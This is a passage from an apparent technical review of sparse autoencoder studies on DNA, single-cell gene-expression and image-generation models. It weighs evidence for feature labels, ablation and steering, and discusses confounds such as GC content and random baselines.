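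The Evo 2 team has shown in the laboratory that it can control the model's designs by choosing among its outputs, without changing its activations. The team wanted DNA that would be open to the cell's machinery in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 generated many candidate pieces of 128 bases, two separate models predicted how open each would be, and a search program kept the best and continued from there. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*, an update published alongside the *Nature* paper, reports that collaborators made the designs and inserted them into mouse stem cells. The measured pattern matched the intended one with scores of 0.92 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The update also describes other uses of Evo 2, including working phages with AI-written genomes, but no DNA designed by steering SAE features.

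## Other DNA models, false labels and causal tests

Researchers have also trained SAEs on DNA models that are much smaller than Evo 2 or were trained on a different task. Some of this work includes checks missing from the Evo 2 preprint, such as ablation and a comparison with an untrained model. It also shows that a feature can match a biological label well for the wrong reason.

### HyenaDNA and Borzoi

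HyenaDNA is a next-token model trained only on the human reference genome, with one base per token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) studied a version with 6.6 million parameters to find out whether a small model has interpretable features. This version is about a thousandth the size of the Evo 2 model that Goodfire studied.

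Their SAE represents each 256-number activation at the third layer with 8,192 features. To name the features, they used predicted binding sites from JASPAR, a public database of binding motifs. They labelled every base of chromosome 14 that lies inside a high-confidence site, counted a feature as active wherever its strength exceeded 0.15, and calculated precision, recall and F1. These sites are only motif matches, with no evidence that a protein binds there.

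Some of the features follow single bases. For example, the peaks of feature f/357 line up with the cytosines along a 500-base stretch. Each base enters HyenaDNA as its own token, so the identity of the current base is part of the input, although Guan and colleagues take the pattern as something HyenaDNA learned. The feature is a sign that the SAE works, but it provides little information about biology.

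Other features match the binding sites of transcription factors, including one involved in muscle development. These features had fairly high precision but varied in recall, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA. They don't describe a control for base composition, which can produce matches like these.

Borzoi was trained on a different task, predicting laboratory measurements of gene activity from DNA sequence, so its training data included information about what the DNA does in cells. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*, a 2025 workshop paper, applied TopK SAEs to Borzoi's early layers. It reports features for the motifs of transcription factors and RNA-binding proteins, and for transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves elsewhere in the genome.

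To identify the motifs, the study derived position weight matrices (PWMs) from the features and compared them with databases of known motifs. A PWM is a table of how often each base occurs at each position of a motif. Hundreds of the matrices had significant matches. Short patterns are expected in Borzoi's early layers because these layers are convolutional, so each activation depends on only a short window of DNA. The features show patterns that Borzoi detects, but not how its later layers combine them to predict gene activity.

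Results for other DNA models are more limited. *Benchmarking DNA large language models on quadruplexes* (2025) used a simple SAE to look for the patterns behind G-quadruplexes, four-stranded structures that form in guanine-rich DNA. Some features turned out to be unimportant or not consistently present in those patterns. *GENOME-FACTORY* (2026), a software library for DNA models, includes an SAE that its developers demonstrated on DNABERT-2. The library fits regressions between the SAE's features and outside measurements such as motif presence or sequence length. The developers call this an initial step, not a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

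### Decode-gLM and the viral feature

In *Decode-gLM* (2025), the broadest study outside Evo 2, Maiwald, Jedryszek and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers and sizes of the Nucleotide Transformer, the masked model with six-base tokens. They found features that matched over 100 kinds of functional annotation.

One feature unexpectedly matched the enhancer of cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common human virus. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene. The Nucleotide Transformer's training data excluded viral genomes, so the model should not have been able to learn this sequence. Maiwald and colleagues traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases, where viral sequence had got into records that were supposed to contain other organisms. Laboratory work is a likely source, because biologists routinely use the CMV enhancer in artificial DNA to switch on the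 genes they are studying.

This is a good result because anyone can check whether the viral sequence is in the database without trusting the SAE. The SAE was useful because it gave researchers a reason to look for the enhancer. An ordinary sequence search would have found it faster, but only if somebody had thought to run one.

Maiwald and colleagues then asked whether the features themselves fall into groups. The direction $v_i$ of each feature is a list of numbers as long as an activation, so it can serve as the input to another SAE. They trained such a second SAE, a Meta-SAE, on the decoder weights of the first. It approximates each feature direction as a sum of a few more general directions $u_j$:

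$$v_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij} u_j$$

Here $b$ is a bias and most of the strengths $g_{ij}$ are zero. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 1, 0) and another has (1, 0, 1). A Meta-SAE could decompose the first as (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) and the second as (1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1). The shared part, (1, 0, 0), might represent what the two features have in common.

In the Nucleotide Transformer, one of these general directions related to several different annotations from HIV. Maiwald and colleagues interpret it as a more abstract concept in a hierarchy, but it could instead reflect pieces of DNA that occur together. Biologists use stripped-down versions of HIV to carry genes into cells. These carriers contain several HIV elements close together, and the same contamination may have brought them into the training data. The result also complicates the idea that a feature is a basic unit, since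 some features split neatly into smaller parts.

### The comparison with an untrained model

An SAE can find features that look interpretable even in an untrained network, because a network with random weights still passes on information about its input, and the SAE can recover some of it. *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in language models, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more generally whether SAEs beat random baselines.

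Features in DNA models with long tokens are especially prone to false labels. TATAAA, the sequence that the TATA-binding protein binds, is six bases long. When it lines up with the Nucleotide Transformer's token boundaries, it is a single token, and a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for a single token even in an untrained model.

Maiwald and colleagues probed a randomly initialised copy of the model for comparison and concluded that their features came from pretraining. This rules out that the labels merely reflect the input tokens and the network's architecture, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. A trained model may have learned to track something simpler that occurs with the labelled element, and a feature for that would pass the same check.

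### Steering DNA models

In *Decode-gLM*, Maiwald and colleagues also used a feature associated with antibiotic resistance to steer the Nucleotide Transformer's predictions towards a resistance mutation in the gene for 16S rRNA, a component of the cell's protein-building machinery. This result is more specific than the early signs of steering that Goodfire reported for Evo 2, but it is a single example, and its success was easy to recognise because biologists already knew the mutation.

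Two related papers from 2026 compare steering in EpiBERT against a random baseline. EpiBERT combines DNA sequence with data from ATAC-seq, an experiment that shows which stretches of DNA are open to proteins. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* examines whether EpiBERT distinguishes laboratory-grown cells from cells taken directly from tissue. It trains BatchTopK SAEs on the model's layers, using matched data from blood, liver and lymph, and ranks features by a contrastive t-statistic. A t-statistic generally divides a difference in means by the uncertainty in that difference, so a feature can't rank highly just because its strength varies a lot.

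The companion paper, *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that ablating the selected features had a large effect, 1.79 standard deviations. Steering closed 11.2% of the gap in predictions between the two kinds of cell, 4.5 times the random baseline, which implies a baseline of about 2.5%. The features therefore carry some of the distinction, but steering them left most of the gap.

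The features were also enriched for transcription factors that define each cell lineage, such as HNF4A in liver. These factors mainly distinguish liver from blood, so although the enrichment makes the features look biological, it doesn't by itself explain why liver cells in a dish differ from those in a body. Laboratory and tissue samples can also differ in data quality.

### How base composition creates false labels

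The most serious criticism of feature labels in DNA models comes from *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* (Ali, 2026). Ali trained TopK SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and found thousands of features that map to transcription-factor motifs. But the usual way of checking such features, comparing them with position weight matrices (PWMs), produces hundreds of spurious matches, mainly because of GC content (the share of bases that are G or C) and repetitive DNA.

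GC content can mislead. For example, the transcription factor SP1 binds the pattern GGGCGG. In random DNA with GC content *g*, G and C each occur with probability *g*/2, so the pattern starts at any given position with probability (*g*/2)⁶. At a GC content of 40%, close to the human average, this is about once in 15,600 positions. At 70% it is once in 544, or 29 times as often.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 windows of 500 bases, 100 have a GC content of 70% and the rest 40%. One feature is active on all the GC-rich windows and no others. By chance, the SP1 motif occurs at least once in about 60 of the GC-rich windows and about 28 of the other 900. The feature detects only GC content, yet as a detector of the SP1 motif it has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.64. A feature active on random windows would have a precision of 0.09.

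The feature's apparent skill disappears if the windows without the motif have the same mix of GC contents as the windows with it:

| Comparison | Active on windows with the motif | Active on windows without it |
|---|---|---|
| All other windows | 60 of 88 (68%) | 40 of 912 (4%) |
| Windows matched for GC content | 60 of 88 (68%) | 60 of 88 (68%) |

The only thing wrong with this feature is its name. A biologist would find the name plausible, because many human genes begin in GC-rich stretches where transcription factors bind.

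Repeats cause the same problem. The human genome contains more than a million copies of Alu, the 300-base sequence that also turned up among the features for structural variants. A motif that resembles part of Alu will match in very many places, so a feature that responds to Alu will seem to detect the motif. This may have happened in Guan and colleagues' work on HyenaDNA. One of the three JASPAR motifs they discuss, MA1596.1, belongs to the protein ZNF460 and closely resembles part of the Alu sequence. A feature for Alu could therefore score well on this motif without representing the protein's binding sites as such.

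### Matching for composition and for binding

Ali's protocol changes the usual check in two ways. It is composition-matched, so the sequences with and without binding have a similar make-up, as in the second row of the table. It is also binding-resolved, meaning it uses information about where a protein binds instead of treating every motif match as a binding site.

Matching is fiddly in practice. The imaginary sample above contains only 40 GC-rich windows without the motif, but the matched comparison needs 60, so a researcher would have to find another 20 elsewhere in the genome. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a study of a different method for explaining DNA models, gives an explicit rule. It sorts the binding-site sequences into bins of GC content 0.02 wide, then draws other stretches of the genome until each bin has the right number. Researchers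 often recommend GC matching without giving a rule, and the study points out that a procedure that returns too few sequences without warning, or a different mix, will change the results.

GC content is also a coarse description of a sequence. Two windows can have the same GC content but very different numbers of C followed directly by G, a pair that is rare in most of the human genome and common near the starts of genes. A feature that detects this pair would still pass a test that matches windows on GC content alone.

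### Ali's ablation test

Ali also ablated individual features and measured how far the models' predictions for hidden tokens shifted, because a matched comparison cannot show whether a model uses a feature. Removing any active feature is likely to change the predicted probabilities a little, so the shift is informative only if it is related to binding.

He ran the test on three transcription factors in both models, with 15 features in each of the six conditions. The factors are a sensible choice because their motifs differ. CTCF, which helps to fold chromosomes into loops, and REST, which keeps genes for nerve cells silent in other tissues, both have long motifs of around 20 bases. GATA1, which controls the development of blood cells, binds a short motif built around the letters GATA. Depending on the condition, between 7 and 14 of the 15 features had the claimed effect.

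The result is more convincing because the two models split DNA into tokens differently, so a quirk of one tokeniser could not easily produce binding features in both.

Ali also ran two negative controls, and neither gave a detectable signal:

- Scrambling the binding labels breaks the link between the DNA and the binding data. If features had still passed, the procedure itself would have been producing positive results.
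- Ablating randomly selected features shows whether the chosen ones are special. If random features had passed as well, the effect would have had nothing to do with binding.

The control with random features may be easier to pass than it looks. A sparse feature is inactive at most positions, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Unless the random features are about as active at the binding sites as the chosen ones, ablating them is likely to have little effect for that reason alone. A harder control would ablate features that are strongly active at the same sites but match no binding data.

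Ali concludes that the models use specific features to represent binding that differs between cell types, not just the presence of a motif. However, these models take only DNA as input, and nearly all the cells in a body have the same genome, so a given sequence produces the same activations whatever the cell type. A feature can still separate the sites that a protein binds in blood cells from those it doesn't, if the surrounding DNA differs. For example, the bound sites might lie near the motifs of other blood-cell proteins. The feature would then represent a kind of sequence that tends to be bound in blood cells, and the cell type would come from the labels.

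Despite these reservations, Ali's is the most careful test of regulatory features in a DNA model so far. It combines a matched comparison with an intervention, and each covers a weakness of the other. Ablation alone would not have shown that the SP1 feature in the example above tracks GC content, because removing a GC feature changes the predictions of any model that uses GC content to predict DNA.

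### Labels that change from layer to layer

*Hidden State Genomics*, published in May 2026, reports less encouraging results. The study trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a second-generation Nucleotide Transformer with 500 million parameters, and tried to label the features by their correlation with reference maps of regulatory DNA. The labels were inconsistent across layers, and the paper concludes that they are insufficient to support causal claims.

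Some inconsistency is normal, since a network transforms its activations from one layer to the next. It is still a problem for single-layer studies, which include most work on DNA models, because a label that holds at one layer may not describe the whole model.

The researchers then studied which stretches of human DNA bind cisplatin, a cancer drug that works by attaching to DNA. They built a graph that links each sequence to the features it activates, and used PageRank to compare the features that are central among binding and non-binding sequences. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link to it. To validate the candidate features, the researchers changed them through the SAE's decoder and used a separate neural network that classifies cisplatin binding.

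Features that suppress the prediction of binding could eliminate the signal on their own, while features associated with binding worked cumulatively, shifting the prediction according to how many other signs of binding were present. This makes single-feature tests harder to interpret, because ablating one binding feature may do little while several others remain. The effect of changing the suppressive features may also be just an artifact of out-of-distribution activations, which a control with random changes of the same size would help to detect.

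*Hidden State Genomics* concludes that the Nucleotide Transformer represents fine details of sequence and evolutionary conservation, and is better suited to local chemistry than to complex regulation spread over long stretches of DNA. The choice of cisplatin binding as the task probably contributed to this conclusion, because cisplatin attaches mainly to neighbouring guanines, so its binding depends heavily on a few adjacent bases. A task that depended on distant enhancers would have been a fairer test of how well the model represents regulation.

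### Composition and position in bacterial promoters

An SAE can't find a concept that the model doesn't represent. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) asked whether DNA models represent the rules of gene regulation. They compared the probabilities that five models give to short sequences, without using SAEs. The sequences have nearly the same composition, but only some have their parts in the right places.

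The test case is the main type of promoter in *E. coli*. The cell's copying machinery attaches to it at two short patterns, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 bases apart. If a mutation weakens TATAAT, other elements can compensate. One is the UP element, a short stretch rich in A and T that lies upstream of TTGACA (further from the gene). It works only in that position, so a model that has learned the rule should score a promoter with the UP element there higher than one with the same bases elsewhere.

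Cheng and Zhang built 650 sequences of 100 bases each and used two main scores. The first measures how often a model gives a weakened promoter a higher probability with compensation than without it. The second measures how often the model gives a higher probability to a sequence with correctly placed compensation than to one with the same elements but the UP element moved between the two patterns. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

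| Model | Prefers compensated to weakened | Prefers correct to misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Evo 2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Nucleotide Transformer (500 million) | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GROVER | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Caduceus | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Hand-written rules with relative positions | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hand-written rules without positions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Only HyenaDNA's 0.63 in the first column was significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests, and it seems to come from base composition. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the UP element with a random sequence equally rich in A and T, HyenaDNA's score barely changed, at 0.62. With a less AT-rich sequence, it fell to 0.54. In the second column, no model showed any sign of preferring the correct arrangement. The test used only 50 misplaced sequences, so it could have missed a moderate preference, but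 not one close to the 0.92 of the hand-written rules.

Cheng and Zhang wrote the relevant biology into those rules, so the rules show only that the test is solvable. They don't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that a model with about 100 parameters can learn what a billion-parameter model can't.

Several of the paper's other claims are stronger than its data. The abstract says that composition matters 46 times as much as position, but this figure is for HyenaDNA alone. It compares changing the background from 30% to 80% AT, which raised the model's log-probability by 21 units, with moving one nine-base element, which lowered it by 0.46. A fairer comparison, between removing the UP element and moving it, gives a ratio of about eight.

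Cheng and Zhang also report that Evo 2 and Caduceus give higher scores to sequences with the UP element in the wrong place, by 0.55 and 0.75 units respectively. HyenaDNA's scores vary by about 4 units between sequences of the same kind, and the experiment used 30 sequences for each position. If the other two models' scores vary as much, differences this small may well be noise.

The claim that larger models are more biased towards composition is based on three models with different designs and training data. Evo 2 has the highest correlation between AT content and log-probability, at 0.96 against HyenaDNA's 0.78, but correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how much one quantity changes with the other. Over the same range of AT content, Evo 2's score rose by 16 units and HyenaDNA's by 21, so the largest model was the least affected.

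AT content doesn't fully explain HyenaDNA's probabilities either. The model gave a higher probability to synthetic promoters with the weakened pattern TGTAAT than to those with the intact TATAAT, even though the intact pattern contains more A and T. Cheng and Zhang suggest the reason is that TGTAAT is more common across the genome. Giving the more common pattern a higher probability would be reasonable for a model trained only to predict human DNA.

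The main weakness of the test is that three of the models had little opportunity to learn the rule. HyenaDNA and the version of the Nucleotide Transformer that Cheng and Zhang used learned from human DNA, which doesn't contain *E. coli* promoters. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as trained on bacteria, but according to the title of the paper that introduced it, it learned from the human genome. Evo 2's training data did include a great many bacteria, and it did no better. It may still have been at a disadvantage, because 100 bases of mostly random background give little indication that the sequence is bacterial.

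Probability is also an indirect measure of what a model has learned about function. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) explains that the probability a DNA model gives a sequence reflects how closely the sequence resembles natural genomes, including whether it contains common motifs. This resemblance often correlates with function, but a model could represent the arrangement of a promoter in its middle layers without much effect on the total probability of 100 bases.

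SAEs could help to settle this. A researcher could run the correctly arranged and misplaced promoters through Evo 2 and look for features that respond to only one of the two sets. Since the sets have the same composition, a feature that reliably separated them on new sequences would be evidence that the model represents position. Related work on regulation is not especially encouraging, though. In models of gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found features that responded specifically to a transcription factor's targets for only 3 of the 48 factors it tested.

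## Models of gene expression in single cells

Models of gene expression take a measurement of a cell as input instead of a DNA sequence. Cells with the same DNA use different genes, and single-cell RNA sequencing shows which ones by counting the RNA molecules from each gene, one cell at a time. The result is a list of thousands of genes and their counts. The list has no natural order, so there are no motifs or exon edges to find. The counts are also rough. Most are zero, and about two thirds of the nonzero counts were single molecules in the tissue data examined in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026).

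Much of the SAE work here concerns Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on about 30 million cells. Both treat a gene as a token and learn by masked prediction. Geneformer receives a list of genes ranked by expression, as *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes, while scGPT receives each gene with a coarse measure of its count.

Each activation belongs to one gene in one cell, although some studies use a single activation for the whole cell. To name a feature, researchers usually list the genes most associated with it and test whether they share a known function. For example, if 300 of 15,000 genes take part in cell division, 20 random genes would include 0.4 of them on average. A feature with eight cell-division genes among its top 20 is probably related to cell division.

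### A simulation with known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the processes at work in a real cell, so real data can't show what an SAE has missed. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated cells from known hidden variables instead. In the larger simulation each cell begins with 100 random numbers $x_j$, which stand for the activity of gene programmes. Three steps turn them into counts:

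1. Add a shift that depends on the cell's batch, as technical noise would: $x'_j = x_j + b$.
2. Switch off the programmes that the cell's type doesn't use: $x''_j = a_j x'_j$, where $a_j$ is 1 for about 30% of programmes and 0 for the rest.
3. Make each gene's count the sum of the programmes connected to it, about 10% of them.

Schuster simulated 100,000 cells with 20,000 genes each, trained ordinary autoencoders to compress the counts, and trained SAEs on the compressed activations. Individual SAE features matched the counts and the $x''$ variables almost perfectly, but none directly matched the original $x$ variables.

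The second step explains much of this. Suppose a programme has $x = 5$ in one cell and $x = 9$ in another, and both cells belong to a type that doesn't use it. Then $x''$ is 0 in both, and the counts contain no information about the original values. This happens for about 70% of the combinations of programme and cell type, so no method could recover $x$ in those cells. The SAEs found the causes that act directly on the counts but missed the earlier ones.

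Principal component analysis and two similar techniques, all simpler than SAEs, recovered the variables about as accurately. Schuster argues that SAEs are still useful for finding unknown features and for steering.

Schuster also checked whether features were linked to the right genes, and reports recovering 75% to 95% of the true links, depending on the threshold for counting a link. But the score doesn't penalize false links. At the loosest threshold, an average feature counts as linked to 80% of all genes, so it would cover about 80% of any list of genes by chance.

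Schuster compared SAE settings on a small simulation with three hidden variables and five genes. SAEs with an L1 penalty gave the best balance between recovering the variables and avoiding duplicate features, with dictionaries 5 to 50 times the size of the activation. TopK did worst, and its number of features per variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size, whatever the value of *k*. Each activation had only four numbers, so the ranking may not hold for large models. The studies of Geneformer, scGPT and AIDO.Cell described below all use TopK.

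Schuster then moved to real bone marrow cells and multiDGD, a model that represents each cell with 20 numbers. The SAE used an average of 186 features to explain those 20 numbers for each cell. One feature grew stronger along the path from stem cells to red blood cells, and maximising it in immature cells changed the expression of genes involved in gas transport, a function of red blood cells. An automated tool attached terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, to 82% of the active features, with an average of about 96 terms each. Many of these terms overlap, but it is still hard to assign a single meaning to a feature with 96 of them.

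### The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, by Ihor Kendiukhov, covers every layer of both models.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers per activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Dictionary size at each layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average explained variance | 81.7% | 90.2% |
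| Features matching a database, by layer | 45–59% | 29–34% |

The totals are weak evidence of how many concepts the models represent. Geneformer's 82,525 is 18 dictionaries of 4,608 features, minus 419 dead ones, so it mostly reflects the dictionary size that Kendiukhov chose. Each dictionary has four times as many features as there are numbers in its layer's activation (1,152). The paper describes a more than seventyfold compression because it divides the total for all the layers by the size of one layer's activation.

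Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main axes of variation in the activations. A feature counts as invisible if its cosine similarity with each of the top 50 axes is 0.7 or less. An equal mixture of three of those axes has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as invisible even though the three axes describe it completely.

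Kendiukhov took the 20 genes where each feature was strongest and compared them with five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulation. Some features are easy to recognise, such as one in Geneformer's first layer whose top genes include MKI67, TOP2A and CDK1, which are all active in dividing cells. The match rate in Geneformer was highest in the first two layers, fell towards the middle and then partly recovered. The rate was lower in scGPT, which may be because Kendiukhov trained the scGPT SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells and the Geneformer ones on a leukaemia cell line called K562.

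The atlas doesn't report how often random directions would match the same databases. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in their own tests of single-cell models. They scored genes along random directions, set negative scores to zero, and found matches to pathway databases at least as often as with trained TopK SAEs. This is probably because genes that work together already have similar activations, so the top genes along almost any direction have something in common. A match rate of 29% to 59% is therefore evidence that the models organise genes by function, but not that the SAE found the right units.

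Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, named features more carefully. For a cell where a feature was strong, they found the most similar cells where it was inactive. They then replaced the first cell's gene values one at a time with those from the similar cells, and recorded how far the feature's strength fell. This identifies genes that affect the feature, whereas a list of top genes might include some that merely occur alongside it. An immunologist found the features easier to interpret than neurons, without knowing which were which, both in scGPT and in a smaller model called scVI. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automated search.

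Some features track how a cell was measured. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both biological and technical signals in Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation, and reduced unwanted technical effects by intervening on features. An earlier version of the study also reported that features for cell types often failed to group cells of the same type across datasets.

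### Ablating features in the atlas

Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-labelled features at layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. The output changed a median of 2.36 times as much at genes that carried the feature's label as at other genes. The highest ratio was 114.5, but only because the change at other genes was almost zero. Ablating a cell-division feature with a ratio of 7.6 had a much larger effect.

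Some of this specificity results from the method, because a feature's label comes from the genes where it is strongest, and ablating the feature changes the activations of those same genes most. Ablating random directions labelled in the same way would serve as a control.

In scGPT the median factor was 0.98, so the effect was no larger at the labelled genes. Kendiukhov attributes this to running scGPT with the same expression value for every gene, because the original values had not been saved. That may be part of the reason, but Zhang and colleagues found that cell types can be identified from scGPT's activations almost as well when every detected gene has the same value, so the substitution probably didn't destroy most of what the model represents.

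### Pathways and regulation

A model can learn which genes work together without learning which gene controls which. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C. In ordinary cells all three rise and fall together, so a model can predict C from B about as well as from A. Silencing A lowers both B and C, but silencing B leaves C unchanged. A model that has learned only co-expression would predict that C falls in both cases.

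To test for regulation, Kendiukhov used measurements of K562 cells in which researchers had silenced one gene at a time with CRISPR interference. The test covered 48 transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of regulatory links, and 52 other genes. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on 20 cells and looked for features whose strength differed from that in normal cells. A transcription factor passed if the top genes of the responding features included more of its known targets than expected by chance.

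Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) passed, below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

Either Geneformer doesn't represent regulation, or the SAE failed to find it because K562 cells are too uniform. To find out which, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on an equal mixture of data from K562 and from immune, kidney and lung cells. At the same layer, 5 of the 48 passed. Kendiukhov considers this improvement marginal and concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer.

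That doesn't follow from the control, which changed only the cells used to train the SAE. The dictionary size, *k* and the type of SAE stayed the same, so the result would also be the same if all such SAEs miss the signal. A more direct check would be to look for the regulatory signal in Geneformer's activations without an SAE, for example by training a simple classifier to pick out a factor's targets.

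The positive results also look unreliable. None of the three factors that passed the first time were among the five that passed the second time. The test makes roughly 120 comparisons for the 48 factors, because about 2.5 features respond to each silenced gene. At an uncorrected 5% significance level, up to six of these comparisons would succeed by chance.

The signal may also have been missing from the input. TRRUST is incomplete, and some of its links may not operate in K562 cells. If a factor's listed targets don't change in the raw counts from 20 cells, missing them is not a failure of Geneformer or the SAE. Running the same test on the raw counts would settle whether the signal was there.

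Work that doesn't use SAEs provides better evidence for Kendiukhov's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues divided the attention between two genes into a part that depends on each gene separately and a part specific to the pair. The first part distinguished TRRUST's regulatory pairs from other pairs fairly well, with a score of 0.80 where 0.5 is chance, but the pair-specific part scored near chance. The apparent success of attention at identifying regulatory pairs seems to come from genes with many links listed in TRRUST.

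They also found that a model can do much of its training task without learning regulation. Beyond the average for each dataset, a fixed offset for each gene and three numbers for each cell reproduced 80% of the variation in the predictions of a model they trained themselves. The most important of the three was the number of genes detected in the cell. The same approximation matched scGPT's predictions about as well, though cell type mattered more there. So the limit may well lie in the models, but the atlas isn't proof of that, and Kendiukhov ran the silencing test only on Geneformer.

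### Steering cell identity in AIDO.Cell

*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* applies a TopK SAE to AIDO.Cell, another single-cell model. About 64% of the SAE's features matched Gene Ontology terms, compared with 34% of the raw coordinates. *Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (Yanovsky, 2026), a journal of a thesis project with the same set-up, reports that the SAE has 5,120 features and *k* = 32, and was trained on a small dataset of blood cells.

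The features also matched more specific terms than the raw coordinates did. But *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), one of the journal's posts, reports that independent component analysis, an older linear method, was almost exactly as specific. As in Schuster's simulation, a simpler decomposition gave much of the same benefit.

Yanovsky steered AIDO.Cell by multiplying a feature's strength by α, so that α = 1 changes nothing. Doubling a B-cell feature raised the expression of B-cell genes in the output, and α = −2 lowered it. In contrast, *Steering single features* (2026) reports that multiplying a feature for defence against viruses by 5 suppressed antiviral genes. The feature's label correctly named the genes involved but did not indicate the direction of the effect. Negative values of α also create feature strengths that the SAE never produces, so a comparison with random directions would be useful.

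In the more ambitious experiment, Yanovsky tried to turn CD4 T cells, which mainly coordinate the immune response, into CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells. He searched for multipliers that would bring the activations of CD4 cells closer to the CD8 average, with a penalty for every multiplier that moved away from 1. In *Steering cell identity* (2026), 931 of 1,144 cells (81%) ended up closer, mostly by a small amount. Because the search minimised this same distance, the 81% is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked.

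The features it selected are better evidence. It changed 51 of them substantially, and their labels included CD8 T cell activation and the killing of other cells, along with some generic terms. Of the genes that are more active in CD8 cells, 70% changed in the right direction. However, the differences it closed were mostly small, and CD8A and CD8B, the genes that define CD8 cells, hardly changed.

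Yanovsky then optimised the predicted gene expression directly. *Latent vs. expression objective* (2026) reports that this brought the most distinctive CD8 genes much closer to their target values, but moved 83% of the cells further from the CD8 average in activation space. A steered cell can therefore look more like a CD8 cell inside the model without having the gene expression of one.

Yanovsky also tested whether AIDO.Cell represents the direction of regulation, using the transcription factor TBX21 and three of its targets. All four genes share a feature. If the model represented TBX21 as the cause, changing the feature at TBX21 should affect the targets more than changing it at a target affects TBX21. *Probing regulatory logic* (2026) found almost no significant difference between the two directions. This fits the co-expression explanation, but the test covers only one transcription factor,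 and steering a feature that the genes share may produce similar effects in both directions regardless of what the model represents. Yanovsky suggests changing the model's representation of TBX21 itself and measuring how far the effect spreads to its targets.

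## Features inside the image generator SDXL Turbo

The effects of steering are easy to see in an image generator, unlike in a DNA or cell model. Surkov and colleagues made use of this in *One-Step is Enough*, a study of SDXL Turbo. They first released it in October 2024 as *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, and an extended version appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

They describe their work as the first to interpret a text-to-image diffusion model with SAEs. At about the same time, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues reported in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that changing a single SAE feature at a single denoising step could change a diffusion model's output in meaningful ways.

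### What the SAEs decompose

SDXL Turbo's U-net keeps a running activation for each position in the image grid. A transformer block reads these activations, takes in information from other positions and from the prompt, and adds its result to them. If $D^{in}_{ij}$ is the activation that enters a block at row *i* and column *j*, and $D^{out}_{ij}$ is the one that leaves, the block's own contribution is

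$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{out}_{ij} - D^{in}_{ij}$$

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on ΔD rather than on the outgoing activation. The outgoing activation also contains everything that earlier blocks added, so a feature found there would not show which block had produced it.

The researchers studied four of the eleven blocks with cross-attention: down.2.1, just before the bottleneck; mid.0, at the bottleneck; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, just after it. They chose these blocks by removing each block's update in turn and looking at the resulting images for five prompts. Removing down.2.1's update changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Removing up.0.1's update eliminated most of the colours and textures. Removing either of the other two updates had subtler effects. Judging five prompts by eye is enough to decide where to start, but it doesn't show that the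 other seven blocks are unimportant.

All four blocks work on a 16 × 16 grid. The finished image is 512 pixels wide, so each grid position covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which limits how closely an edit can follow an outline.

### Training and reconstruction

SDXL Turbo generated the training images from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a large collection of machine-written image captions, making one image per caption in a single denoising step. Each image supplied 256 vectors per block, or 384 million in total for each block. A vector contains 1,280 numbers, and the main dictionaries have four times as many features, 5,120. Each block has its own TopK SAE for all 256 positions. None of the features were dead at the end of training.

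Explained variance rises with both *k* and the size of the dictionary:

| *k* | Dictionary size | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
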